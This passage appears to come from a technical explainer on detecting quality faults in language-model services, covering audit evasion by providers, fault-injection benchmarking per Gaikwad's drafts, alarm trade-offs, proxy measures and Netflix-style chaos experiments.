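Even partial recognition helps the provider. Suppose it sends 10% of its customers' requests to the previous version of Qwen, but recognises half of the test prompts and always answers those with the right model. Then only 5% of the auditor's requests go to the previous version. For the outside provider's version in the table, this lowers the chance of detection with 200 requests from 69% to 19%.

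Providers can also make testing harder without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface. Chauvin and colleagues could then no longer request a single token through OpenRouter. OpenAI may have made the change for a reason unrelated to testing. The extra tokens would raise the yearly cost of an hourly check only from $0.14 to about $1.70.

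An honest provider could make outside checks much stronger by returning a few identifiers with each answer. The most useful would be the exact model version, the system prompt version, the effort setting, and a code for the server group. The provider could use random codes and change them daily so that competitors learn less about its fleet.

With a group code, people could combine their results by group. If 1,000 volunteers each sent ten scored prompts to the invented fleet, each group would receive about 200 prompts, enough for a good chance of detecting a fall in its success rate from 90% to 80%. Without the code, the same 10,000 answers would give only an overall rate, which would hide the fault. A code would also make complaints on public forums far more useful to engineers.

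A dishonest provider could return false codes, so the codes mainly help detect accidental faults. Secure hardware that certifies which program is running would give outsiders stronger evidence, but the provider has to install it, and it wouldn't catch a bug in the certified program.

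## Testing whether the monitoring would notice

If a monitor raises no alarm, the fleet may be healthy, or the monitor may be unable to detect a fault. Suppose one server group in the invented fleet is faulty on 5% of days. An alarm on the overall success rate goes off on about 6.5% of days with the fault and 2.3% of days without it, so a day without an alarm lowers the probability of a fault only from 5% to 4.8%. Comparing the 50 groups detects the fault on about 44% of the days it is present, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability to 2.9%. If the monitoring is what Bajaj calls "evaluation-blind" to the fault, the absence of an alarm leaves the probability at 5%.

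Records of past incidents can't show how good a monitor is, because faults that nobody noticed aren't in them. Missing more faults can even make an operator look faster, as Gaikwad points out in *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (2026). If an operator resolves five obvious faults in one hour each and five subtle ones in 21 hours each, its average resolution time is 11 hours. If it stops noticing the subtle ones, the average falls to one hour.

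Fault injection avoids this problem. The operator causes a fault on purpose, so it knows when the fault began and how large it was.

### A proposed procedure

Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, proposes a way to test whether monitoring would notice faults in language-model services. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. It is one person's proposal and contains no results from a real monitor. The first version, dated 11 August 2026, was still the latest in early December and expires on 12 February 2027. A companion draft, *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (2026), defines the terms but still describes the methodology as unwritten.

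The operator first builds an isolated copy of the service, sends it artificial traffic at a constant rate, locks the monitor's settings and decides which signal will count as a detection. The copy then runs without a fault for at least five minutes and at least ten times the length of the monitor's averaging window. This baseline period shows how much the measurements normally vary.

Next, the operator injects a fault of known size and records when it starts. To lower the success rate from 90% to 80%, for example, a program could replace one good answer in nine with a bad one. The trial ends when the monitor raises an alarm or a time limit runs out. The operator then removes the fault and waits until the measurements return to normal and any alarm clears. Otherwise, the monitor might treat the next fault as part of the last one and suppress the alarm. Gaikwad requires at least 20 trials for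 each combination of fault type, size, pattern over time and traffic level. Detection usually takes longer when traffic is low because the monitor has fewer requests to measure.

Gaikwad treats two faults as equivalent if they change the same measurement by the same amount. But stray Thai words and a forgotten plan could lower the success rate equally, and a check for unexpected characters would catch only the Thai words. Operators should therefore also inject realistic faults, such as the silent errors that Gu and colleagues collected from real serving software.

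TinyChange is a set of altered models that Chauvin and colleagues used to compare outside tests. Its changes come in graded sizes, so researchers can find the smallest one that each test reliably detects. When weights were removed from a model, log-probability tracking detected the loss of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions detected the change only when at least one weight in 16 was removed, and the test that compares tokens at matching positions detected it only when at least half were removed.

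### Five results from an invented test

Suppose a monitor scores 100 answers an hour from each server group and raises an alarm if 25 or more are bad. The operator tests it in 20 trials of up to 20 hours each, lowering the success rate of an isolated copy of one group from 90% to 80%. The monitor raises an alarm in 19 of the trials, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 19 hours. The operator can calculate all five of Gaikwad's measures from these results and some further trials.

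| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection latency | Time from the start of the fault to the alarm | Median 5 hours, longest 19 |
| Detection coverage | Share of injected faults that the monitor detects | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Smallest detectable fault | Smallest fault for which coverage reaches a chosen level, here 90% | A fall of 10 points |
| False detection rate | Alarms when there is no fault | 0 in 1,200 hours |
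| Boundary masking | Share of the fault that disappears before it reaches the point where the monitor observes it | 40% |

The latency figures leave out any fault that the monitor missed, so they mean little without the coverage. A monitor that detects only one fault in ten could still have a short median latency. Gaikwad also requires the 95th percentile of latency, but under Gaikwad's incident terminology, a figure can't be called that if it comes from fewer than 20 values, because it would be the largest value. Twenty trials are therefore too few if the monitor misses even one fault.

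Twenty trials also give only a rough estimate of coverage. With 19 detections in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 75% to nearly 100%.

To find the smallest detectable fault, the operator repeatedly halves a range of sizes. Suppose the monitor detects a 14-point fall in all 20 trials and a 6-point fall in only 5. The operator next tries 10 points and gets 19 detections, then 8 points and gets 13, then 9 points and gets 17. Only the 10-point and 14-point falls reach 90% coverage, so the smallest detectable fall is 10 points, though one more detection at 9 points would have lowered it to 9.

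Gaikwad stops this search at twice the measurement's normal standard deviation. Here the hourly success rate has a standard deviation of 3 points, so the search would stop at 6 points. That limit makes sense for a monitor that checks each hour separately, but it is too strict for one that adds up evidence over time. CUSUM, for example, can detect a 4-point fall after about a week of daily samples of the same size.

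To measure the false detection rate, the operator has to watch the healthy copy for at least as long as all the faults lasted in total, about 1,000 hours in this example. Even 1,200 hours without a false alarm would not rule out a rate of 0.25% an hour, because the chance of seeing no false alarms at that rate is $0.9975^{1200}$, or about 5%. Across 50 groups, that rate would produce three false alarms a day.

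Boundary masking needs measurements in two places. Suppose the operator injects the 10-point fault in the model, then measures the success rate again after a program that retries any code that doesn't compile. If the fall there is only 6 points, the masking is

$$1 - \frac{6}{10} = 40\%$$

A monitor placed after the retries would have to detect the 6-point fall, which it did in only 5 of 20 trials. It can't detect a fault that begins after the point where it observes the answers.

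The whole test would take more than three months on a single copy of the group. Gaikwad allows a shorter version for initial checks, as long as the operator labels it as reduced.

### Missed faults and false alarms

An operator can shorten detection latency by making the alarm more sensitive. Gaikwad therefore forbids publishing a latency without the false detection rate. The next table shows the calculated effect of changing the same hourly monitor's alarm limit.

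| Bad answers in 100 that trigger the alarm | False alarms across the fleet | Median time to detect a fall to 80% | Chance of detection within 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 a day | 2 hours | Nearly 100% |
| 23 | 1 a week | 3 hours | Nearly 100% |
| 25 | 1 every two months | 5 hours | 94% |
| 28 | 1 every six years | 20 hours | 50% |

A limit of 23 looks like a good compromise here, because it removes most of the false alarms and adds about an hour's delay. For a mild fault, the same change would cause more missed detections.

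*Run-time Failure Detection via Non-intrusive Event Analysis* (2023) reports the same trade-off between speed and accuracy in experiments on a cloud platform. The least accurate detector was also the fastest, because it raised an alarm whenever it met an unfamiliar sequence of events. Another detector, which had a very strict limit to prevent false alarms, detected failures too late.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* also covers reset time, or how long an alarm continues after engineers fix the problem. A long reset time can confuse staff or lead them to ignore alarms.

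### Injecting a fault into part of the fleet

Gaikwad's fault types include one that affects a single model version while the others on the same service work normally. An operator can apply the same idea to a server group, a region or a type of session. The result then needs to include both the share of requests affected and the severity of the fault for those requests.

The table compares two monitors that each score 5,000 answers a day. One tracks the overall success rate and raises an alarm if it falls two standard errors below 90%. The other scores 100 answers from each of the 50 groups and raises an alarm if any group has 21 or more bad answers. The figures show the smallest falls each monitor has an 80% chance of detecting in one day.

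| Server groups affected | Overall success rate | Comparison of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2% of requests) | 60 points | 14 points |
| 5 (10%) | 12 points | 8 points |
| 10 (20%) | 6 points | 7 points |
| 50 (100%) | 1.2 points | 4 points |

Neither monitor is better in every case, so an operator has good reason to run both. These calculations assume an idealised fleet, and an injection test would show whether the real monitors do as well. Testing four shares and five severities, with 20 trials of each combination, would take 400 trials. The calculations can help the operator choose which combinations to test first.

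Comparing groups can still miss a fault that is spread evenly across them, like the Claude Code bug in long-idle sessions. The operator would test for this by injecting such a fault into long-idle sessions and checking whether a comparison by idle time detects it.

The test traffic should pass through the normal router and include realistic sessions, and the staff watching the monitor shouldn't know which group has the fault. Gaikwad's drafts also describe faults that grow gradually or come and go. An intermittent fault would be a good way to test whether the monitoring would catch problems like Anthropic's top-k bug, which depended on batch size.

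### When cheap measures move the wrong way

Scoring answers is expensive, so an operator may prefer to watch a proxy, a measure that is easier to calculate and should fall when quality falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested several proxies against a known loss of accuracy.

In the main experiment, three models each had 30 conversations of 100 turns about changing quantities, such as the stock in several warehouses. A program calculated the correct answer at every turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When the model received a correct summary of the current stock instead of the conversation history, its accuracy over the later turns was 65% to 71%.

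One proxy, stability, measured how similar a model's replies were when it answered the same turn three times. Another, coherence, measured how rarely consecutive reasoning steps contradicted each other. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and its coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. In a replay of a shorter experiment with the same model, both measures rose as accuracy fell. A model that has recorded a delivery wrongly can give the same wrong answer every time, and can reason from the wrong stock level without contradicting itself.

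Şenol then tested whether detectors based on such measures could give a useful warning. A detector had to catch the initial collapse; catch later, planned changes in difficulty without raising false alarms in steady conversations; and give a warning before an accuracy-based alarm did in more than one model. No detector passed any of these three tests. In one model, a rule based on coherence raised alarms in 11 of 18 conversations with a planned change, but also in 6 of 12 steady ones. In the other, it raised alarms in 16 of 18 and 3 of 12. The initial collapse was especially hard to detect because it began on the first turn, before the detectors could establish a healthy baseline.

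Before relying on a proxy, an operator should test it on known faults and check that it moves in the right direction. An alarm for falling stability would have stayed silent throughout GPT-4o-mini's collapse.

The experiment says much less about monitoring a whole fleet, partly because a single conversation provides so little data. Şenol derives the smallest fall in accuracy that a simple alarm can detect from $m$ conversations and the last $W$ turns of each:

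$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $\beta$ is the chance of detection, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of a single score before and after the fall. With a normal accuracy of 80%, 20 turns per conversation, 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable fall is about 24 points from one conversation, 10 points from six conversations combined and 5 points from 18. An operator can combine thousands of conversations. When Şenol combined six at a time, an alarm based on accuracy detected every type of planned change in two models, but it also went off in one of the four steady sets.

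The experiment also had no server groups, and the models were fairly weak. Every conversation with the full history got worse, so there was no healthy group to compare with a faulty one. Stability might work better for other faults, such as a sampling bug that makes repeated answers differ. Accuracy can fall as a conversation grows even when the servers are healthy, so operators should compare sessions of similar length.

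### Injecting faults while people use the service

A test on an isolated copy may miss problems that depend on real users and routing, but a live test harms people. If the operator ran the 20 trials described above on one live server group, the fault would last 151 hours in total and cause about 12,600 extra bad answers, some of which could be harmful advice or damaged code. Gaikwad therefore prohibits the procedure on any service that people are using.

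Netflix injects faults into its live service, as Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019) describe in *Automating chaos experiments in production*. One example experiment disables the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. The fault affects 1% of users, and another 1% form a control group. If the rest of the system works properly, people in both groups can still play films.

Netflix runs experiments only on weekdays from nine to five, when engineers are available, and the experiments together can affect at most 5% of traffic in any region. An experiment stops automatically if it harms too many customers. Error counts were a noisy signal of harm because one device that kept failing could raise the count for its whole group, so the engineers had to make the error limit much less sensitive.

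These safeguards suit Netflix because it can count failed attempts to play a film within seconds of their happening. A bad answer from an AI service may take much longer to recognise, and by then the user may have acted on it. Netflix also had trouble detecting faults limited to one rare brand of television. Including more of those televisions in an experiment would make such faults easier to detect, but Netflix was reluctant to expose more owners to them.

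*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) reports that some authors recommend injecting faults in a shadow environment instead. An AI operator could do this by sending copies of real requests to an isolated group of servers with deliberate faults, though it would still need permission to use those requests.

Even a safe test may not resemble the next real fault. In one Netflix experiment, a service returned errors and the rest of the system handled them well. In a later incident, the service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them, which the experiment had not reproduced.
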